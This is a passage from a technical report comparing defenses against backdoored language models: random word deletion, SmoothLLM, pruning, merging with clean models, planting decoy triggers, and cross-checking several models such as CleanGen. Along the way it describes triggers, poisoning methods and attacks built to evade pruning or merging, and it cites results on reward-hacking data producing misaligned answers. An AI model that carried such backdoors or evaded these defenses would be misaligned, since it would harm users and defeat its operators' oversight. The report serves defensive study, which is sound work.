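All these certificates require control of training, so nobody can apply them to a finished model. They also hold only if the trainer followed the procedure. A trainer who tampers only with the random numbers, as in one of the 2022 constructions, poisons no examples, so a bound on the number of poisoned examples offers no protection.

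### Deleting words at random

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so defenders add noise to text by deleting, masking or swapping words or characters. The simplest method keeps each word with a fixed probability and deletes the rest. If the trigger is three words long and the backdoor needs all of them, keeping 30% of words leaves the trigger whole with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. In a vote among 11 such copies, the chance that most of them contain the whole trigger is below one in a million.

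Unfortunately, random deletion is just as likely to remove the request's words as the trigger's. At that rate, "Write a function that finds a customer by name in our database" might become "function a by our". The table compares triggers of one and three words with a request that depends on five particular words.

| Share of words kept | One-word trigger survives | Three-word trigger survives | All five key words survive |
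|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Random deletion can disable the trigger without disrupting the task only if the trigger depends on more words than the task does. This is often true of classifying movie reviews, where many words indicate the same sentiment and a third of them can be enough for a classifier, but it is rarely true of following instructions.

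Against one-word triggers, voting can work worse than using a single altered copy. If the defender keeps 90% of the words, a single copy loses the trigger one time in ten. In a vote among many copies, about nine in ten still contain the trigger, so the vote almost always produces the payload. The defender would have to delete more than half the words for the vote to block it.

Stability is also the wrong goal for much of language. The 2022 accuracy bound requires the correct answer to change slowly as the input changes, but "Delete the old backups" and "Keep the old backups" differ by one word and ask for opposite things. A model certified against any one-word change would have to respond to both in the same way.

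### Results on language models

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a backdoored language model. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks across the whole answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The researchers used LLaDA-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with backdoors triggered by a single word or emoji. They randomly deleted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of each prompt and let the model answer once, without a vote over several answers.

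When Cao and colleagues deleted less than 10% of the prompt, attack success mostly stayed above 90%. That is close to what chance predicts, since a one-word trigger survives 5% deletion 95% of the time. When they deleted 10% or more, the share of acceptable answers fell below 60% for the backdoored model and below 70% for a clean model, which had scored 85% on intact prompts. So deletion harmed the answers well before it made the trigger unreliable. They also tried paraphrasing, which left attack success at 95%.

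A follow-up from November, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), uses masking to locate the trigger instead of averaging it away. The method hides one prompt token at a time, then measures how much the predicted answer changes and how well the surrounding words predict the hidden token. A token is suspicious if hiding it changes the answer a lot and the surrounding words predict it poorly. This avoids damaging the rest of the prompt, but the defense now depends on detecting the trigger.

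The best-known form of smoothing for chat models is SmoothLLM, which targets jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It randomly changes a set share of the characters in each copy of the prompt. A separate classifier then sorts the model's answers into harmful and harmless, and the system returns an answer from the larger group. The system needs the classifier because free-text answers, unlike an image model's labels, almost never match word for word.

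SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that a jailbreak string stops working entirely once *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success declined gradually as they changed more characters, and it did not drop to zero. For random swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

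attack success = 0.292·*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

This gives about 4.4% at six changed characters and never less than 1.3%. When a consecutive block of characters was replaced instead, the fitted curve leveled off at about 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker certificate, which allows a small probability that the attack survives *k* or more changes. An operator who accepts a 5% risk per altered copy would set *k* to 6 for this attack, and a vote among 10 copies would then typically block it at least 95% of the time. This is a sensible fix for jailbreaks if the attacker does not adapt. It is much harder to use against backdoors, because the operator has to measure how quickly the attack stops working as the number of changes increases, and someone who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test. Results from jailbreaks are a poor substitute, because jailbreak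 strings tend to be more fragile than triggers.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues that certificates for prompts depend on the attack being local, for instance confined to a fragile string at the end of the message. If the attack is spread through the meaning of the message, the certificate does not apply, and the defended model is no safer than the unprotected one.

The password case comes closest to meeting this condition. If the password is long and the backdoor needs every character, a few random changes in each copy will break the trigger, and the chat model will refuse the harmful request in most copies. The vote is also easy to take, because the model either refuses or complies. If the password is short or the backdoor tolerates errors, the operator has to damage the whole message to break the trigger, which gives ordinary users worse answers even when there is no attack.

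In the date case, the trigger may be a single number, which survives mild deletion in nearly every copy of the prompt. Heavier deletion removes details that the programmer needs. Even if most copies lost the year, the system would still have to choose among different programs, some of them subtly insecure, and a vote requires a judge that can tell which ones are secure.

This defense works less well when a topic triggers the hidden behavior, because one surviving mention may be enough. If an agent reads ten words that each point to the topic, randomly keeping only 30% of words still leaves at least one of the ten 97% of the time. Also, if ten copies of the agent run with working tools, one copy can leak private data before the votes are counted. The copies must therefore only propose actions, and the system must wait until the vote is over before carrying any out.

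## Pruning and retraining without knowing the trigger

Rewriting and smoothing add work to every request. A defender who has the weights can instead treat the model once, before it serves any users. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 9 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls this "blind backdoor removal" because the defender treats every model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Most treated models will presumably be clean, so any loss of accuracy will mainly affect models that didn't need treatment.

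Pruning and retraining assume that the backdoor either uses parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle or uses parts that the defender can weaken without weakening the useful ones. If the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills depend on the same weights, removing the backdoor damages those skills.

### Fine-Pruning

The standard method comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, who worked on networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Earlier research had found that triggers activated neurons that stayed silent on clean inputs. A neuron in these networks outputs

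*a* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*),

a weighted sum of its inputs *x* plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. The defender needs some clean data and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in one late layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
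4. Retrain what is left on clean data, which took a few minutes in these experiments.

Retraining alone can fail because it has no effect on silent neurons. When *w*·*x* + *b* is negative, a small change to *w* or *b* leaves the output at zero, so the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, is also zero. If the backdoor's neurons are silent on every clean input, retraining on clean data will never change them.

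Pruning alone can fail when clean inputs also activate the backdoor's neurons. Liu and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade pruning in this way. On the face network, pruning reduced the attack's success only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the speech network, pruning cut an ordinary attack's success to 13% while reducing accuracy by 4%. The same protection against the pruning-aware attack reduced accuracy by 55%. But because clean inputs activate these neurons, retraining can change them, so evading pruning this way leaves the backdoor exposed to retraining.

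| Network and attack | No defense | Retraining only | Pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The table shows attack success rates. The combined method never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success there, while the other attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer. Retraining alone was enough for the face network, so its backdoor neurons were presumably at least slightly active on clean data.

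A defender without triggered inputs can't tell when to stop pruning. In the ordinary attacks, success collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender would not see that collapse, because they can measure only accuracy on clean inputs.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) relies on a different sign of tampering. When its neurons are deliberately disturbed, a backdoored classifier fails unusually easily and tends to give the attacker's label even on clean inputs. This sign is harder to use on a chat model, which has no fixed list of labels.

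### Finding the neurons that matter in a language model

Chen and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning among rival defenses on language models, where it did much worse. On Llama-2, classifying sentiment and emotion, it reduced attack success from 74–100% to 14–54%. One backdoor in a chat version of DeepSeek-R1 responded to scenarios such as a conversation about robbery or drugs, and Fine-Pruning raised its success rate from 75% to 85%. On a code-writing Llama model, Fine-Pruning cut attack success only from 43% to 35%, and the share of test problems the model solved fell from 7% to zero.

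Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, look for neurons that change when the backdoor is active instead of neurons that are idle when it isn't. They don't have the trigger, so they search for substitutes:

1. Search for short strings that make the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, and keep the strings that reliably get such requests answered.
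2. Measure each neuron's average activity on harmful requests containing these strings, *A*_trig, and on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, *A*_normal.
3. Mark a neuron if both averages are positive and *A*_trig is larger by more than set absolute and relative margins. In some parts of the network, also mark a neuron if its average changes sign by more than the absolute margin.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a factor of 0.1 or less.

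The method affects about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four kinds of backdoor, it reduced the average success rate of attacks using the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%, compared with 29.9% for a standard pruning method. The treated models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. After treatment, 10.5% of attacks still succeeded on Llama-2-7B and 0.2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

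These are strong results for the password case, but the test relied partly on knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues kept a substitute string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The search is also specific to one kind of payload, because it looks for strings that unlock harmful answers. In the date case, the defender would instead have to search for strings that make code less secure, which requires a reliable way to recognize insecure code.

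A search like this may also find ordinary jailbreaks in a clean model. That would not be much of a problem for a treatment that every model receives, since the operator would be glad to weaken those jailbreaks too.

### Merging with a clean model

Chen and colleagues' own method, Lethe, avoids having to find the right neurons. The customer of an untrusted fine-tuning service takes the original base model, trains it cheaply on about a tenth of the data, and blends the result with the service's model:

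θ_merged = [sin((1 − *t*)φ)/sin φ]·θ_suspect + [sin(*t*φ)/sin φ]·θ_clean.

Each θ is a model's full list of weights, φ is the angle between the two lists, and *t* sets the proportions. When the angle is small, as expected for two versions of the same base model, this is close to the weighted average (1 − *t*)·θ_suspect + *t*·θ_clean. Setting *t* to 0 keeps the backdoor, and setting it to 1 discards the service's work. The method assumes that some value in between disables the backdoor and keeps the skill.

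In one test, the backdoor required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Merging alone cut its success rate on emotion classification from 100% to 12.9% on Llama-2 and 1.8% on DeepSeek-R1. The full method also adds dictionary definitions to each prompt. It cut the success rate of the chat backdoor with scenario triggers from 38% to 8% on Llama-2 and from 75% to 16% on DeepSeek-R1. This second test is the closest to the case this report covers, although the backdoor produced a harmful answer rather than leaking private data.

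Lethe changed the accuracy of two clean models by less than one percentage point, and training took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for ordinary fine-tuning. When the attacker had prepared for the merge, attacks on five models succeeded 8.6% to 15.3% of the time after treatment. That is higher than for most ordinary attacks, but far below the 71% to 100% without a defense.

The main limitation is that the customer needs a trustworthy base model, which someone who downloads a finished model of unknown origin may not have. If the base model learned a backdoor from poisoned web text, both models contain it, and merging them is unlikely to remove it. The code tests also used an obvious payload, an extra line that prints a taunt, so they provide little evidence about subtly insecure code.

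Merging is less reliable against some triggers. Kim and Lee tested an older version, Fine-mixing, which replaces a random half of the weights with those of a clean model and then retrains on 128 clean examples. They compared it with retraining on the same 128 examples alone. For Llama2-7B with abusive replies as the payload, attack success was as follows:

| Trigger | No defense | Retraining only | Fine-mixing |
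|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

A defender can't train a model to ignore an unknown trigger, but can plant triggers of their own, train the model to ignore those, and hope that the attacker's trigger stops working too. Kim and Lee's defense does this in two stages. First, the developer adds four made-up triggers to the fine-tuning data. Each appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with its own string of nonsense. Then the developer continues training on 128 clean examples, with and without these triggers, to minimize

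*L* = CE(*x*, *y*) − λ·log σ(π(*y* | *x*_d) / π(*y*_d | *x*_d)).

The first term is the usual training loss for giving the right answer *y* to instruction *x*. In the second, *x*_d is the same instruction with a planted trigger, *y*_d is the nonsense answer paired with that trigger, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and σ is a function that rises smoothly toward 1. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely than the nonsense one. The weight λ is 0.1.

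On Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success to 3.7% or less for all four triggers in the table above, with either abuse or refusal as the payload. Kim and Lee attribute this to the model learning partly shared representations of all the triggers. Before the second stage, the planted triggers sometimes produced the attacker's payload, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the nonsense.

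The defense makes the model worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of instructions correctly after training on clean data, but between 76.6% and 88.9% after training on poisoned data with the defense. The poisoned data causes some of that loss, since the undefended models also scored below 90%.

The number of planted triggers is a more serious problem. On a smaller Qwen model, planting four triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but planting six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many planted triggers teach the model to respond to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't run the test that shows four is better than six. The method as tested also requires control of the fine-tuning, so it doesn't help someone who receives a finished model.

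In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied whether removing one backdoor from a trained model removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight harmless backdoors. These switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or made the model state that its name was Bob or Alice. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation.

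On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly intact. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors survived almost every removal aimed at another kind of behavior. A control run on about 84 million tokens of the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so retraining on clean data does not explain their removal.

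To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the activity of each component of the network. If *d*_i(ℓ) is the average change in component ℓ caused by removal *i*, the distance between two removals is

CASD_ij = Σ_ℓ |*d*_i(ℓ) − *d*_j(ℓ)|.

The changes are all measured on inputs containing the trigger of the backdoor in question. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the distance between that removal and the other backdoor's own removal was below a certain level. The rank correlation between this distance and remaining attack success was about 0.7 in one model family and about 0.9 in the other two. The distance explains transfer after the fact, but a defender can't use it to predict whether a removal will suppress an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

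Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors in a suspect model and then removing them, in the hope of also removing any the attacker planted. Some of their evidence supports this. In models that had learned to switch languages during their original training, removing a lower-case backdoor added later also weakened the language switching. But nearly all the triggers had the same form, so the models may only have learned to ignore three strange words in a row. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. An ordinary topic used as a trigger has even less in common with these strings, so the method may not remove it.

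### Whether the backdoor is separate from the rest of the model

Li and colleagues found that many triggers still work when altered. One backdoor in Llama-2 activated on 66% of harmful requests with "Current year: 2024" in the prompt, 54% with only "2024", and 30% with only the fragment "Cur". The trigger's position in the prompt usually made little difference. This helps a defender, who can look for an approximate trigger instead of the exact one. But the password models that Souly and colleagues trained still refused when the trigger was slightly wrong.

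The same study gives less reason to expect that pruning idle neurons will remove a backdoor. In the middle layers of Llama-2, adding a trigger to harmful requests made the model's activity less like its activity on other harmful requests and more like its activity on harmless ones. The backdoor seems to work through the model's existing distinction between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. An operator can't remove that distinction, because the model needs it to refuse anything.

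Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked more closely at models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ_j *h*_j·*d*_j.

Each direction *d*_j is a feature, and *h*_j measures how active it is. A feature detects the trigger if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on others, including ordinary requests for translation. To test whether the feature also controls the behavior, the researchers checked whether setting *h*_j to zero on triggered prompts stopped the switch, and whether adding *d*_j on ordinary prompts caused one.

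Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the triggered behavior. This was typical of features in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The features that controlled the behavior were mostly in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Even there, detecting the trigger did not reliably show that a feature controlled the behavior. For the French trigger, two types of autoencoder both found features that detected it perfectly, but removing the selected features reduced language switching by up to 79 percentage points with one type and by at most 6 with the other.

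A defender who prunes whatever responds to a trigger may therefore remove a useful sign of the trigger and leave the backdoor working. Li and colleagues' method carries this risk because it selects neurons by how they respond, although their low attack success rates show that it selected enough of the right neurons in the models they tested. Antoun and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same models, in which the triggers reused the components that normally handle the output language. Disrupting the whole path can block the trigger, but it also damages normal abilities. Targeting individual features can separate the two more finely, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those features.

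When the trigger is a date, its overlap with ordinary inputs could help the defender. If the defender retrains the coding model on secure code with many different stated years, including future ones, the clean data would contain the trigger, and training would work directly against the payload. The same applies to a topic if the retraining data covers it and shows the agent behaving properly. Nobody can cover every topic, but broad retraining data improves the odds of including the trigger, which it can't do for a random password.

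### A starting point that training cannot leave

Retraining starts from weights that the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that an attacker might find weights from which retraining on clean data never removes the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before retraining. With enough noise, retraining amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much noise is necessary.

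Four years later, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in their paper on undetectable backdoors that such starting points exist. Any network can be turned into a larger one that computes the same function and has a gradient of exactly zero for any loss the defender chooses. If the original contains a signature-based backdoor, so does the new network, and gradient descent cannot remove it even if the defender trains on triggered examples with the correct answers.

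The proof covers only gradient descent, so pruning or added noise might still remove the backdoor, although some purpose-built backdoors survive heavy pruning. A careful defender would also be suspicious of a network that training can't change at all. The more realistic danger is a backdoor that survives while the rest of the model learns normally, as happened when Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples.

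### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison rather than weaken it. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned a model that had no backdoor on a mix of poisoned and clean examples. They did not retrain a model that already had a backdoor, nor did they merge models, which Lethe does.

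In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These lists were the poison, though they contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on them never answered in German. A copy trained on them plus 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect.

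Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so training can attribute the German to the task and largely ignore the name. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible. The expected strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c)),

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and *q* measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists a change linked to the task or to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 3%.

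The effect also appeared with a more worrying behavior. In that experiment, the poison consisted of examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, under a system prompt that asked for the cheating. After training on the poison alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the poison made up only 20% of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed near its original level.

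This shows that a defender has to be careful about where retraining data comes from, but not that retraining a backdoored model on clean data strengthens its backdoor. With 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for the German backdoor to appear, so a large retraining set that is 99.5% clean could plant a new backdoor in the model it was meant to repair. Kim and Lee used only 128 clean examples partly because a person can read that many.

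## Comparing the answers of several models

Instead of altering a suspect model by pruning or retraining it, an operator can send the same request to several models and compare their answers. This method assumes that models from different sources don't share the same backdoor. If that assumption holds, a triggered input makes one model produce the payload while the others answer normally, and the disagreement alerts the operator, who doesn't need to know the trigger. The method also works if several models have different backdoors, as long as no single input triggers more than one.

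### Voting, refusing and replacing tokens

Majority voting returns the answer that most of the models give. It needs at least three models and fails if the same trigger works on most of them. Refusal on disagreement returns an answer only when all the models agree. It needs only two models, and a single clean one can block the payload, but a single compromised or unreliable one can also stop the system from answering.

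Engineers accept this drawback where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs computed the position of the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed by too much. The aircraft could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. A chat model can similarly decline to answer, but an agent that has moved half of a company's files may be unable to stop safely.

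CleanGen, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compares two models while the answer is being written. It pairs the suspect model with a reference model, which can be weaker but must not have the same backdoor. For each token *x*_t that the suspect model proposes, it computes a suspicion score

*s*_t = *P*(*x*_t | *x*₁, …, *x*_t₋₁) / *P*_ref(*x*_t | *x*₁, …, *x*_t₋₁),

which is the suspect model's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. A score of 20 or more counts as suspicious. With invented probabilities, the password case would go like this:

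1. The suspect model reads a harmful request that contains the password and proposes four tokens: "Sure", a comma, "here" and "is".
2. The reference model scores all four in one pass. The suspect model gave "Sure" a probability of 95% and the reference model gives it 0.5%, so the score is 190.
3. CleanGen discards "Sure" and everything after it. The reference model writes one token in its place, "I".
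4. The suspect model continues from "I" with "can help with that". It gave "can" 90% and the reference model gives it 3%, a score of 30, so the reference model replaces it with "can't".
5. The suspect model continues with "help with that". Both models now find these words likely, so they stay.

In the original tests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on requests without a trigger, so the suspect model still wrote nearly all of an ordinary answer. Each token took 1.3 times as long on average when CleanGen checked four tokens at a time, compared with 1.85 times when checking one at a time.

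Five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time without CleanGen and at most 3% of the time with it, and the models lost almost no helpfulness. CleanGen also worked when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attacker. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it on three newer backdoors in Llama 2, and their success rates fell from 90% or more to zero.

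The threshold limits which payloads CleanGen can catch. Since no probability exceeds 100%, a token can only score 20 if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less. A payload therefore gets through if the reference model gives each of its tokens more than 5%. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that CleanGen stopped a fixed, out-of-place sentence every time, but when the payload was a wrong answer to the task, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. CleanGen also scores each token separately. If ten tokens in a row are each ten times as likely under the suspect model as under the reference model, none is flagged, even though the suspect model is ten billion times as likely to write the whole sequence.

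### Why shared causes dominate

Suppose an operator takes a majority vote among three models, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now add a 2% chance that one shared source, such as a poisoned dataset, compromises all three. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.7%.

The shared source accounts for about three-quarters of this. The table shows the chance that enough models are compromised for the payload to get through.

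| System | Independent causes only | With a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 6.9% |
| Majority vote of three | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Majority vote of five | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Three models that must all agree | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Comparing models still more than halves the risk, but using more than three reduces it little further. The middle column overstates the risk, because attackers who don't coordinate would probably choose different triggers, and two compromised models would then rarely misbehave on the same input. This makes the shared cause even more important. The 5% and 2% are illustrative, since the true rates are unknown.

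### Programs and models that fail together

There is little direct evidence on how often models share backdoors, but plenty on how often they share ordinary mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program for a simple missile-defense system without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Most were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. About half of the faults affected more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

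*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, which wrote programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the first tests failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

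Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. Most of the benefit came from outvoting rare, very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But that group did hardly better than a single program at the 95th percentile, which failed 429 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones, and it should do the same with backdoors.

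Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly said that the two are related. A buyer who picks models from different companies could therefore still end up with near-duplicates.

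Voting can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent models that a group is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Among smaller models that estimated unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 estimates from different models worth about 1.65. The three models in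 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) were closer still when they made forecasts, with a correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have one of 0.1 to 0.3.

Mixing strong and weak models can help. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the group's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. Mixing models from different developers is less reliable. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. An operator should therefore measure how correlated the models' errors are.

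Comparing models in pairs can miss a shared cause of failure. Three models could each fail on half of all questions, with every pair statistically independent, and still all fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. This result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that an operator who relies on pairwise correlations could underestimate how often all the models fail together.

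Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Models may fail on the same question because it is hard, even if no trigger would affect them all. Models that make very different mistakes could also share a backdoor that none of the test questions triggers. Error correlations are probably better evidence about conditional behaviors that nobody planted, since similar training can produce similar side effects.

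### Shared data, shared ancestors and distillation

Public web text is the most obvious way for several companies' models to pick up the same backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used worked at every model size they tested, so the same few documents could affect both a large commercial model and a small open one. Mixing strong and weak models makes ordinary mistakes more independent, but it may not help against a shared backdoor. Differences in later training might help, because some models could lose a backdoor that all of them had learned, and their answers would start to differ. In further experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output language, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

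Shared base models are a more direct problem, as they are for merging. Two chat models with different names may both be fine-tuned versions of one open model and inherit its backdoor. CleanGen makes this more likely because the suspect and reference models must split text into the same tokens, so the reference usually comes from the same family. In the original tests, the attackers had planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, so clean models from the same family were available. If the backdoor were in the base model, both models would give the payload a high probability and the suspicion score would stay low.

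Many developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), most earlier backdoors did not pass from the original model to the new one, but backdoors designed with distillation in mind did. An operator should therefore ask suppliers which base model they started from and whose outputs they trained on, and count models with a common ancestor as one vote.

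### When honest answers differ

As with smoothing, refusals are easy to compare, but free-text answers require a measure of similarity. A defense can compare the answers' meanings, for example with a third model, though that model may itself be compromised. It can also check the probability each model assigns to the other's answer, as CleanGen does for single tokens.

The baseline for any such measure should be the normal variation between honest answers to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined a claim that language models all write alike and found that much of the reported similarity existed because the models were answering the same prompt. An operator who calibrates a detector on unrelated texts would likewise mistake the effect of a shared prompt for agreement. For example, a secure login page and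 an insecure one look very similar compared with a poem, so the detector would count them as agreeing.

If the test is strict enough to detect small differences, ordinary variation between honest models will set it off. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, and honest models disagree enough to raise an alarm on 5% of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests, there would be about 50,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. Refusing every flagged request would irritate users, and having a person check each one would be expensive. Running three models also costs about three times as much as running one.

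A weak reference model can lower a stronger model's performance, because a correct answer that only the stronger model can produce looks just like a payload. In *Merge Hijacking*, where the reference model had been fine-tuned to classify news, performance on three tasks fell from 74–85% to 57–70% with CleanGen running. Raising the threshold would preserve more of the stronger model's answers, but it would also let more payloads through.

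### Whether the models should criticize each other

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution about letting the models discuss their differences and correct each other. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

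Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat partly helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements. Agents in ordinary teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less on a second task, building a news recommender.

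Srinivasan and colleagues did not test backdoors, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show how well models from different companies would check each other. It does show that adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for the result. An operator who compares models should assign the comparison to one component that can block the output, ideally an ordinary program with fixed rules. The models should also answer separately, as the students in 1986 did, because a message from a compromised model could persuade the others or contain their trigger. Asking one model to judge whether another's answer is harmful is a different defense, in which the judge does not need to produce its own answer.

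### The three cases

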